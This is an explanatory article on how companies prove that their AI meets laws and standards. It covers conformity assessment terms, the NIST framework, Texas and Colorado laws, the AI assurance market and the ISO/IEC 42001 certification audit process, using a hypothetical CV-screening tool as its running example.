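# Proving that AI conforms to rules and standards through certification, attestation and third-party audit

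## What it means to prove that AI conforms to a rule or standard

Companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) face requirements from laws, standards, customer contracts and, in many cases, their own policies. Conformance means meeting those requirements. Proving it to outsiders is a separate task, and most of the methods are older than AI. Certifiers, accountants and test laboratories have done similar work on factories, financial records and electrical goods for decades.

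Much of the vocabulary comes from two bodies that write international standards, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). They call the whole activity conformity assessment, and ISO standards and EU law use "conformity" to mean conformance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the activity as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, where a requirement is any "need or expectation that is stated", whether detailed or general. The demonstration can also show that the requirements are not fulfilled.

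### From requirement to reliance

Every form of proof follows the same steps. Someone states a requirement, and someone turns it into criteria, which are written requirements precise enough for an assessor to judge evidence against. The assessor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and draws a conclusion. Somebody else, who has usually seen none of the evidence, then relies on that conclusion when deciding whether to buy, insure or invest.

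Suppose an employer wants its contract with the seller of a CV-screening tool to require that the tool treat men and women fairly. Nobody can check "fairly" without defining it, so the two sides agree on a criterion: the tool must recommend women for interview at no less than 80% of the rate at which it recommends men. A tester runs 10,000 past applications through the tool, which recommends 30% of the men and 27% of the women. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, so the tester concludes that the tool meets the criterion. The employer's hiring manager reads the word "passed" and starts using the tool.

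Each step can leave something out. The criterion does not cover age or disability, and a tool that ranked men and women equally badly would meet it. The past applications may have come from a different kind of employer. The hiring manager may take "passed" to mean "lawful", although nobody examined whether the tool was lawful. Assessors call these boundaries the scope of an assessment, meaning the systems, sites, period and questions it covers.

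A test result can also go out of date, since the company may update its model a week later. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. The older remedy is what ISO/IEC call surveillance, in which the assessor repeats parts of the work at intervals and can suspend or withdraw the original statement of conformity. This works better for a factory line that changes once a year than for software that changes every week.

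### Who does the checking

Assessments differ in the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product or organisation. If the CV-screening company hires a consultant to run an internal audit, ISO and IEC still count it as first-party, because the consultant works under the company's control. A second-party assessor has an interest as a user, such as the employer considering a purchase or a purchasing agent acting for it. ISO and IEC also include consumer groups and some regulators in this class because they represent users. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The EU's notified bodies, which member states designate to assess products under EU law, are third parties.

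ISO and IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so a certifier whose client pays the fee can still be a third party. They define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, and an assessor can be independent without being impartial. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) sets rules for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. A certifier may not sell those clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or run their internal audits, even under another name, because it would then be assessing its own advice.

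Third-party assessment gives people outside the company a reason to believe the result, but the assessor sees only what the company agrees to show. The company's own engineers know the tool best and can look at anything.

### Tests, audits, certificates and attestations

Testing means measuring a characteristic of something by a set procedure, as the tester did with the 10,000 applications. Someone must still decide whether the result is good enough. An audit is broader. The auditor systematically examines evidence against criteria established beforehand, and may read policies, interview staff and sample records as well as look at test results. An audit does not always end in a certificate.

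Certification is a third party's formal statement that an organisation, product or system meets a standard, usually valid for a set time. When a company makes the statement about itself, the ISO/IEC term is declaration. Accreditation is an authoritative body's recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. Companies mix these words up. For example, Workday (2025), which sells human-resources software, announced that it had achieved "ISO 42001 accreditation", but it had been certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

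"Attestation" causes more trouble, because three professions use it for three different things.

- For ISO/IEC, attestation is the issuing of any statement, based on a decision, that something fulfils the specified requirements. Declarations, certificates and accreditations all qualify. Such a statement conveys assurance but gives no legal guarantee by itself.
- For accountants, it is work that leads to a signed report, under professional standards, on a claim by a company's management. The SOC 2 report, which software buyers often request as evidence of a supplier's security, is a familiar example. "Attestation report" is the clearer name.
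- For computer engineers, it is a signed message from secure hardware. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software that it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key whose origin the manufacturer vouches for. The recipient checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that the approved software should produce. "Cryptographic attestation" is the clearer name here.

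A cryptographic attestation can show, with more certainty than any accountant could, that a CV-screening service is running exactly the model that a tester examined last month, but it doesn't show whether the model is fair. A company's own declaration might address fairness directly, with only the company's word to support it. A sales page can use the word "attested" for the cryptographic evidence, an accountant's report or the company's declaration.

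### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the justified confidence that an assessment gives its readers, and accountants distinguish two levels of it. For reasonable assurance, the accountant collects enough evidence to conclude that management's claim is fairly stated in all material respects. This confidence is high but not absolute, because accountants work from samples and people can hide things. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, often mainly questioning staff and comparing figures, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. American accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review.

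Suppose the CV-screening company claims that a person looked at every rejection the tool proposed between January and June. In a review, the accountant might ask the manager how the checking works and compare the monthly totals of proposed rejections and human decisions. In an examination, the accountant would also draw a sample of rejections, look for the reviewer's entry in the log for each one, and test whether staff could have added entries afterwards. Both engagements can end in a clean report, but the accountant writes "in our opinion" after an examination and "nothing came to our attention" after a review. A reader who misses that difference will trust the review too much.

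These two grades come from accounting, and they do not specify how much an auditor of an AI developer should see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Four things an assessor can examine

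A company can submit its management system, a control, a product or a model's behaviour for assessment. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. A control is a single safeguard within that work, such as a review before release. The product is what the customer buys, and the model's behaviour is the output it produces from the data it receives.

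| What the assessor examines | A typical question about the CV-screening company | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Does the company assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct its mistakes? | Whether any particular tool is fair or accurate |
| Set of controls | Did the limit on who can change the model work from January to June? | Whether these were the right safeguards to have |
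| Product | Does this version, with its instructions and records, meet the requirements for such tools? | How each employer sets it up, and what the next version does |
| Model's behaviour | How does the model rank a given set of CVs? | How it ranks other CVs, and whether the company would notice a fault |

A pass in one row is weak evidence about the others. The company could hold a bias review before every release, as its procedures require, and still ship a tool that marks down older applicants, if those procedures don't define what counts as a failure. Or the model could do well in testing while any engineer on the team can replace it that night. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system from a partial view, such as a test of one component. ISO and IEC keep separate standards for certifying management systems and for certifying products. A product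 certifier may reuse a management-system certificate to avoid duplicate work, as ISO/IEC note, but the product still needs its own assessment.

A finding about how a company governs its AI does not settle what its software did to a particular job applicant, as Workday's recent history shows. Workday reported that the audit firm Schellman had certified its AI programme to ISO/IEC 42001 and that the security firm Coalfire had evaluated it against a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two results differ in scope, since Workday lists particular products beside the certificate and the whole company beside the NIST attestation. A year after the announcement, the company had to face claims that its software had unlawfully weeded out job applicants at other firms, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening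 Tools* (2026). The plaintiff says that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). A court may reject these allegations, but both documents could be valid whether Workday wins or loses.

### Why the NIST framework has no certificate

The AI Risk Management Framework is probably the best-known American guidance on managing AI. Congress directed NIST to develop it as a voluntary resource, and the agency released version 1.0 in January 2023. It consists mainly of desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify organisations or products against it, as Modulos, a vendor in the field, states.

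The reason is that NIST left the second step of the chain, turning a requirement into criteria, to the user. One outcome in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is that an organisation has shown its system to be safe, with the remaining risk within its risk tolerance. But *AI RMF 1.0* does not prescribe a tolerance, and where no law or industry rule supplies one, the organisation defines its own. One CV-screening company might accept a gap of two percentage points between men and women, another a gap of ten, and both could report the same outcome. Organisations may also choose which outcomes to apply, and can use as many or as few of the suggested actions in NIST's companion Playbook as they like.

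NIST did this on purpose because it wanted guidance that was "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and that organisations of any size, in any sector, could use. It also acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to measure AI risk in a robust and verifiable way, which would have made firm thresholds hard to defend. Measuring AI risk is still difficult. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft from August 2026 that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests instead of relying on one test for everybody.

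A company that advertises a NIST attestation, as Workday does and as its competitor Dayforce does in *Trustworthy AI* (2026), has a private assessor's opinion. Before the assessor gave it, someone had to settle which outcomes to include, what evidence would count and how much was enough. A buyer can't tell from the word "attestation" whether those choices were demanding or lenient, so a careful buyer asks for the criteria. NIST (2025) encourages organisations to write profiles, which are versions of the framework for a particular use, and gives hiring as an example. A hiring profile with numerical limits would give an assessor something definite to check, though the company, not NIST, would have set those limits.

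The buyer should also ask which version the assessor used. NIST is revising the framework, and the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity and inclusion, so an attestation from 2025 may cover outcomes that the next version lacks.

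Guidance that offers no certificate can still matter in court. Modulos notes that alignment with the framework supports a legal defence under a Texas law, HB 149. Because there is no official certificate, a company that wants to use that defence would have to bring evidence of what it did.

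## Why AI companies are asked for proof, and who sells it

An employer shopping for a CV-screening tool can read the brochure and watch a demonstration, but can't see how carefully the seller tested the model. Economists call this gap between what the seller and the buyer know an information asymmetry. George Akerlof explained its effect on a market in his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", using the example of used cars, where a lemon is a car with hidden faults. Buyers who can't tell good cars from lemons will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and then the price falls too.

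### When a certificate changes the price

Suppose that half the companies selling CV-screening tools are careful and half are careless, with these figures for each sale:

| | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the tool to an employer | £100,000 | £40,000 |
| Cost of making it | £80,000 | £30,000 |
| Cost of passing a strict assessment | £10,000 | £70,000 |
| Cost of passing a lax assessment | £10,000 | £10,000 |

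Without certificates, an employer expects a tool to be worth £70,000 on average and will pay no more than that. A careful seller would lose £10,000 at that price, so it leaves the market. Employers realise that only carelessly made tools remain, and the price drops to £40,000. Some employers would have paid £90,000 for a good tool, and careful sellers would have made one for that price, but these sales never happen.

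If sellers can now get a certificate by passing a strict assessment, the careful seller will spend £10,000 to pass, because it already has its test results and records. The careless seller would have to spend £70,000 on reconstructing records and repeat audits. Employers will pay £100,000 for a certified tool and £40,000 for any other. The careful seller makes £10,000 on each certified sale. The careless seller would make nothing with a certificate and £10,000 without one, so it doesn't apply, and employers are right to trust the certificate.

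If the assessment is lax, the careless seller also pays £10,000 and passes, and it makes £60,000 a sale for as long as employers believe in the certificate. Every seller then gets certified, and employers notice that certified tools are no better than average and go back to offering £70,000. The careful seller now needs £90,000 to break even, so it leaves again. With these figures, the certificate works only if it costs the careful seller less than £20,000 a sale and the careless one more than £60,000. Michael Spence made the general point in 1973, writing about education as a signal to employers, that a signal is informative when it costs more for those who lack the quality.

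Unlike the seller of a used car, the seller of an AI system may not know its quality either. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems comply with existing UK regulations. Publishing everything would not close the information gap. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so they want auditors to see them on everyone else's behalf.

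Buyers do say that outside checks would sway them. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, reports that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. But BSI sells that kind of validation, and leaders who say it would increase their trust may not pay £60,000 extra for it. The public also relies on shortcuts. In DSIT's focus groups, people judged technology by certificates and kitemarks, but also by word of mouth and whether they knew the brand.

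### Laws that reward conformance

Some laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York City's rules on hiring tools, require a check. DSIT cites a study by British regulators which suggests that more UK buyers of assurance now look to those two laws when deciding what to buy. Other laws make the check optional but give a company a legal advantage if it can show that it followed a recognised framework.

One such law is the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of state law that HB 149 created, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure.

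The defence is narrower than vendors' summaries suggest. A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. The NIST framework matters only for the internal review, which counts if the company also "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile (a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for systems that produce text, images and the like) or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

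The legislature did not name ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to it could argue that it counts as a recognised framework, but the statute gives certificates no special weight, and the company would still have to show that its own review found the violation. Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the chapter, and only after giving notice. If the company fixes the problem within 60 days, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. For most companies, this chance to avoid a suit is probably more useful than the defence.

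Colorado went further with a 2024 act, which it has since repealed and replaced. The act required developers and deployers (the companies that use a system) to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an affirmative defence for a company that followed a designated risk framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations. The act named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Deployers could also cite a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework as evidence of reasonable care, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A certificate would have been useful evidence in either case.

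The start date of Colorado's AI law slipped from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Three days later, a federal court stayed enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, according to National Law Review. In May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act does not impose a duty of reasonable care or require a risk programme, and it drops the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Complying with it is not a defence under any other law.

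The new act will still create demand for evidence, but of a different kind. A developer must tell each deployer about the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data behind it, and must give notice of material updates. Both must keep records for at least three years. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination under state law, the court divides fault between the employer and the developer, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. This gives employers more reason to vet developers beforehand. The details are not final. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on the rules for 26 October, and the attorney general has until 1 January to adopt them.

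Congress could still displace some of this. As of late November 2026, the federal government had tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. It would not affect general law or rules for deployers, and one of its two sponsors wants stronger state laws to survive.

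Building a compliance programme around one state's defence is therefore somewhat risky. TrustArc's *Colorado AI Law SB24-205 Compliance Guide* described the window before enforcement began on 30 June 2026 as "narrow" and offered a free trial of its research software. Anyone who bought the software because of that date was preparing for duties that Colorado has since dropped, although the records may be useful elsewhere.

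### Customers, insurers and investors

Governments are large customers, and defence ministries have particular reason to doubt suppliers' claims. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* attributes demand in that sector to the risk of high-consequence errors, policy requirements and the need to assess AI providers' claims. Public bodies turn to third parties because they lack the skills and staff to check these claims themselves. Slow procurement and confusion about what assurance firms offer hold demand back. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of frontier developers through procurement, with the strongest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Such a rule can increase demand for audits without a new statute, because companies have to produce the evidence to win the contract.

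Private buyers usually begin with a questionnaire. A bank might send every prospective supplier 150 questions about security, privacy and AI, and another bank will ask much the same questions in different words. A CV-screening company with 60 such potential customers would have to write 9,000 answers. A certificate or an accountants' report lets the company answer many of the questions by attaching one document, though buyers still send the questionnaires.

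Large sellers use certificates in this way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 and told customers a year later that a follow-up audit had produced no findings. The certificate covered only four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. A buyer whose questionnaire has only a yes/no box for ISO 42001 would not learn of that limit from the answer.

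Most accounts of demand mention insurers and investors, but there is less evidence for their role. techUK, the British technology trade association, writes in *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026) that insurers are "beginning to price for it" and that procurement and investors' due diligence are making assurance a baseline expectation. It offers no figures, and it has a stake as a partner in the government's programme to build up the assurance profession. The reasoning is sound enough, since an insurer that cannot tell careful clients from careless ones faces the same problem as Akerlof's car buyer, and so does an investor valuing a start-up.

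Most users of assurance are concerned about their reputation, according to the economic analysis for DSIT. Specialist assurance firms get much of their business from financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where outside checks were already routine. Many buyers would not recognise the more technical kinds of assurance, and a seller cannot charge them more for passing a check they have never heard of. In DSIT's survey, 94% of respondents had heard of compliance audits, 62% of bias audits and only 35% of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

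### One set of evidence for several frameworks

A company that sells in several places faces overlapping lists of requirements. It can reuse evidence across them by drawing up a mapping (often called a crosswalk), a table that links every requirement to the records that help to satisfy it. For example, a report on the CV-screening company's test on 10,000 past applications could serve at least four readers, though each would need further evidence.

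| Who asks | What the test report helps to show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, under its contract | The tool recommends women at no less than 80% of the men's rate | Results for that employer's own applicants |
| Assessor using NIST's framework | The company measures bias | The risk tolerance that the company set for itself |
| Texas court | The company looked for violations by testing | Proof that it found this violation in that way |
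| Employer in Colorado, from 2027 | The tool's known limitations | Intended uses, data categories and notice of later updates |

Mapping one framework's requirements to another's saves work when both require the same information, but it can mislead when the requirements only share a term. "Risk assessment" might mean risk to the company in one framework and risk to job applicants in another, and software that matches the headings will mark both as done.

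Most of the assurance providers interviewed for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, stressed the importance of well-defined, universally accepted standards, although some wanted standards specific to each use. DSIT found that differing frameworks and terms restrict trade in assurance between countries, and it promised a tool to help firms translate the terminology. Until the frameworks converge, providers can also sell help with translating between them.

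### Who sells the proof

DSIT counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK in 2024. Only 84 were specialists. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were companies that had built assurance for their own use of AI. They sell either advice, training and procedures or technical tools for assessing AI systems. Much of this "assurance" therefore helps customers prepare but gives them no independent verdict. BSI says the large share of developers raises concerns about independence.

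Several trades compete for the work.

- **Certification bodies** such as BSI certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI counts KPMG Australia among its clients and also tests algorithms and datasets.
- **Accounting firms** are moving in as well: the four largest are launching AI audit programmes, as BSI understands it.
- **Testing start-ups** probe models for bias, errors and security holes. Most of the UK's specialist firms are small or very small.
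- **Non-profit evaluators** such as METR and Transluce study the most capable models. DSIT left non-profits out of its count because they don't provide commercial services, so its figures miss some of the best-known names in the testing of frontier models.
- **Compliance-software vendors** sell programs that track laws, store records and map them to frameworks. The result is an orderly file, which an independent assessor may or may not ever open.

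Customers then have to judge the assessors, which creates the same lemons problem again. An employer that can't tell a good tool from a bad one is unlikely to do better with auditors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of the goods and services on the market as "currently unclear". Certifications in AI assurance skills exist, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. BSI warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. As an established certifier, it has a commercial interest in saying so, but the government's account supports the warning.

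The remedy in the ISO/IEC system is accreditation, but the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems does not cover consultants who sell other kinds of "AI audits". For the wider market, the UK government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individual assessors because it judged the market too immature for the other options. A consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for IT, began work in June 2026. According to techUK, the consortium's tasks for the first year are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from clients.

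### Market size, certificates and prices

The best official estimate of the market comes from the UK, where DSIT put the 524 suppliers' gross value added at £1.01 billion and their workforce at about 12,600. The specialists accounted for £0.36 billion of the value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in, so it is smaller than their sales. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, misreported the £1.01 billion as revenue. DSIT judged the UK market larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the United States, Germany or France.

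Forecasts are much less reliable. In November 2024, DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years. Ten months later, the UK government forecast more than £18.8 billion by the same date, provided that barriers to AI adoption came down. The first forecast implies growth of about 18% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024, and the second about 30%. Both come from a ministry that wants the industry to grow. DSIT's estimate of unmet demand was also very uncertain, ranging from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion.

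Vendors' estimates are worse. Dialectica's *The Market for AI Governance and ISO 42001 Adoption* values the global market for AI governance at $197.9 million in 2024, well under a fifth of DSIT's figure for assurance in the UK alone, so the two must define their markets very differently. Dialectica then projects $6.63 billion by 2034 and gives a growth rate of 49.2% a year, but ten years at that rate would produce about $10.8 billion. Because these figures are inconsistent, readers can safely ignore the forecast.

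The 2024 results of ISO's yearly survey, as reproduced in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), show 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. They have no entry for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, although they include another standard with only 26 certificates. ISO and IEC published the AI standard only in late 2023, so its absence from the results doesn't show how popular it has become since.

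The survey's count of certificates for ISO 9001, the long-established quality standard, rose 76% in one year, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024, probably because of a change in who reported. Mesopartner, a consultancy, had already pointed out that important certification bodies drop in and out of the survey, which makes comparisons over time unreliable.

Prices are the hardest figures to find. Certifiers and accountants usually quote for each client, and the fee depends on the number of staff, sites and AI systems in scope. ISO's survey counts certificates and sites but not fees. The fee is also only part of the cost, since staff have to write procedures, collect records and attend interviews. Quotes are comparable only if they cover the same scope and include the follow-up audits, because a low price may cover a narrower scope or only the first visit.

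### Does certification protect big companies?

Critics complain that certification favours incumbents because its costs are fixed. The careful seller described earlier could afford to spend up to £20,000 per sale on its certificate. If certification costs £100,000 a year in fees and staff time, whatever the size of the company, an established seller with 100 customers spends £1,000 on each, while a start-up with four customers spends £25,000 on each. The start-up therefore loses money on every sale, even though its tool is just as good.

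A large company can also spread the cost of a certificate it doesn't deserve over many sales. If a big, careless seller with 100 customers spent £700,000 on consultants and paperwork to pass, the certificate would cost it £7,000 a sale and let it charge each customer £60,000 more. A flat cost that keeps out a careful newcomer may therefore not deter such a seller.

Some evidence suggests that cost and delay keep firms from seeking certification. A UK government roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the expense. The roadmap also warns that certifying assurance processes could shut out smaller assurance firms and make it harder for them to update their methods. Neither point shows what ISO/IEC 42001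 costs a small AI company, and the costs of complying with the EU AI Act are a separate dispute.

Defenders of certification reply that the start-up is worse off without it. Without a certificate, buyers rely on the brand, as the people in DSIT's focus groups did, and a new company doesn't have an established one. In the example, the unknown careful seller is offered £40,000 for a tool that costs £80,000 to make. A certificate gives that seller a way to compete with a famous name, and one audit may replace dozens of questionnaires. Many small firms do use standards. They made up much of the sample of 861 in CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*, where regulation and supplier requirements were among the reasons for using standards, though a survey of users leaves out firms that gave up on them.

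The reply is convincing only if the assessment is strict and costs less for smaller jobs. A start-up that pays for a lax certificate still can't show that it is better than its rivals. An assessor can keep costs down by assessing only one product, accepting records the company already keeps, and charging by the number of systems it examines. These savings are limited, because properly testing a hiring model takes much the same data and skill whether the seller has five employees or five thousand.

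## ISO/IEC 42001 certification of AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and a company of any size can seek certification to it. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM now hold certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. CEPA calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". A certificate means that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages its AI. CEPA adds that it does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Claude.

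### What the standard requires

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO's other management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, use the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so a company already certified to one of them can reuse part of its work. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text unchanged.

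| Clause | What the company must do | What the CV-screening company might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Define its role, the parties with a stake in its AI, and the scope of the system | A written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy and a list of who answers for what |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks and impacts, choose controls | A list of risks with a decision on each |
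| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | Engineers' training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and reassess at intervals or when significant changes arise | A bias-test report for each release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Audit reports and minutes |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | A log of failures and fixes |

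Under Clause 6, the company decides how much risk it will accept. It must assess how the AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who both work for the certifier Schellman, advise doing this impact assessment before the formal risk assessment, because it shows which risks to look at. The CV-screening company might find, for instance, that its tool gives lower scores to applicants with a gap in their employment, and that many of these are women who took time off to raise children.

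In the risk assessment, the company estimates how serious and how likely each problem is and compares the result with its own risk criteria. If it decides the employment-gap problem is unacceptable, it must choose a treatment, such as removing employment dates from the model's inputs and testing every release. Management must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The company then compares its chosen controls with Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls in nine groups. These include a way to report concerns about an AI system, records of where data came from, and event logs kept at least while the system is in use. None of the 38 is compulsory in every case, and the company can add its own. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* correctly describes the standard as not mandating specific AI controls. However, the company must list the necessary controls in a statement of applicability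 and justify what it has included and left out.

### From application to renewal

Suppose the CV-screening company wants a certificate covering its ranking tool. It writes down the scope, runs the management system long enough to build up records, does an internal audit and holds a management review. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a guide from the large certifier DNV, places the internal audit and the review before the certification audit.

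DNV also suggests considering a preliminary evaluation by the certifier, to find and correct problems before the official process. But the newer rules for AI certifiers allow them to look at a client beforehand only to settle the scope and check readiness. They may not do anything at this stage that amounts to an audit or justifies shortening the official one.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether the auditors can do their job without it. If they can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. A company can therefore be certified without anyone outside it having seen the model's code.

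*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by the American accreditation body IAS, describes the audit's two stages. Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors read the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and check that the company is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. They point out weaknesses that could become nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement). If the company is far from ready, the certifier may repeat stage 1 or cancel stage 2.

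In stage 2, the auditors visit the company to see whether it does what its documents describe and whether the management system is effective. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. If the company's procedure calls for a bias test before every release, and it made 40 releases last year, the auditors might choose ten and ask for the test reports. If engineers skipped the test for two of the 40, there is about a 56% chance (30/40 × 29/39) that neither is in the sample and the auditors see a perfect record. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015) states that audits rely on sampling and cannot guarantee full conformity. The auditors also assess whether the system enables the company to meet its legal obligations, but they do not check whether the company complies with the law.

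A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. One missing report out of ten would probably be minor. Four missing reports would raise serious doubt about whether the company controls its releases, which could make the nonconformity major. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can also amount to a major one. The auditors must describe the evidence in detail but may not suggest a cause or a solution, so the company must work out why its engineers skipped the tests.

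The company must close every major nonconformity before it can get a certificate, and must have a plan for correcting each minor one. If the certifier can't verify within six months of the end of stage 2 that a major nonconformity has been corrected, the certifier must repeat stage 2. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision.

The certificate normally runs for three years. If the certifier grants it on 1 July 2027, the first surveillance audit must take place by 1 July 2028, another in 2029, and the recertification audit in 2030, before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits are on-site visits that need not cover the whole system, but the auditors always review internal audits, complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and how the company refers to its certificate. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. If the company refuses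 surveillance audits or stops meeting the requirements, the certifier must suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the company hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

A company that releases a model every week will put out about fifty versions between annual surveillance audits. It must promptly tell the certifier about changes such as a new owner, new key staff or a major change to its processes, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), but a new model is not among the examples. The auditors may therefore not learn that a model has been replaced until they return, when they will mainly check whether the company followed its own procedure for changing it.

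### Who checks the certifier

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and two standards govern how they work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to the certification of all management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), adds rules for AI.

Under the AI rules, every auditor needs university-level education or training, four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI systems. Each auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and, in the last five years, have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three such audits. The team as a whole must know all 38 controls, understand bias and data quality, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part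 of the management system responsible.

One year of AI-related work is not much for someone who has to judge whether a bias test makes sense. Team leaders normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after 2025, three information-security audits are enough. BSI reports a shortage of qualified auditors, which probably explains this concession.

A certifier can undercut its rivals by spending less time on each audit, so ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time. A separate annex gives worked examples. The general standard already requires certifiers to record and justify the length of each audit, considering the client's size, complexity, sites and risks. The hours of technical experts and trainees don't count towards the total, so a one-day visit by one auditor and three technical experts counts as one day of auditing.

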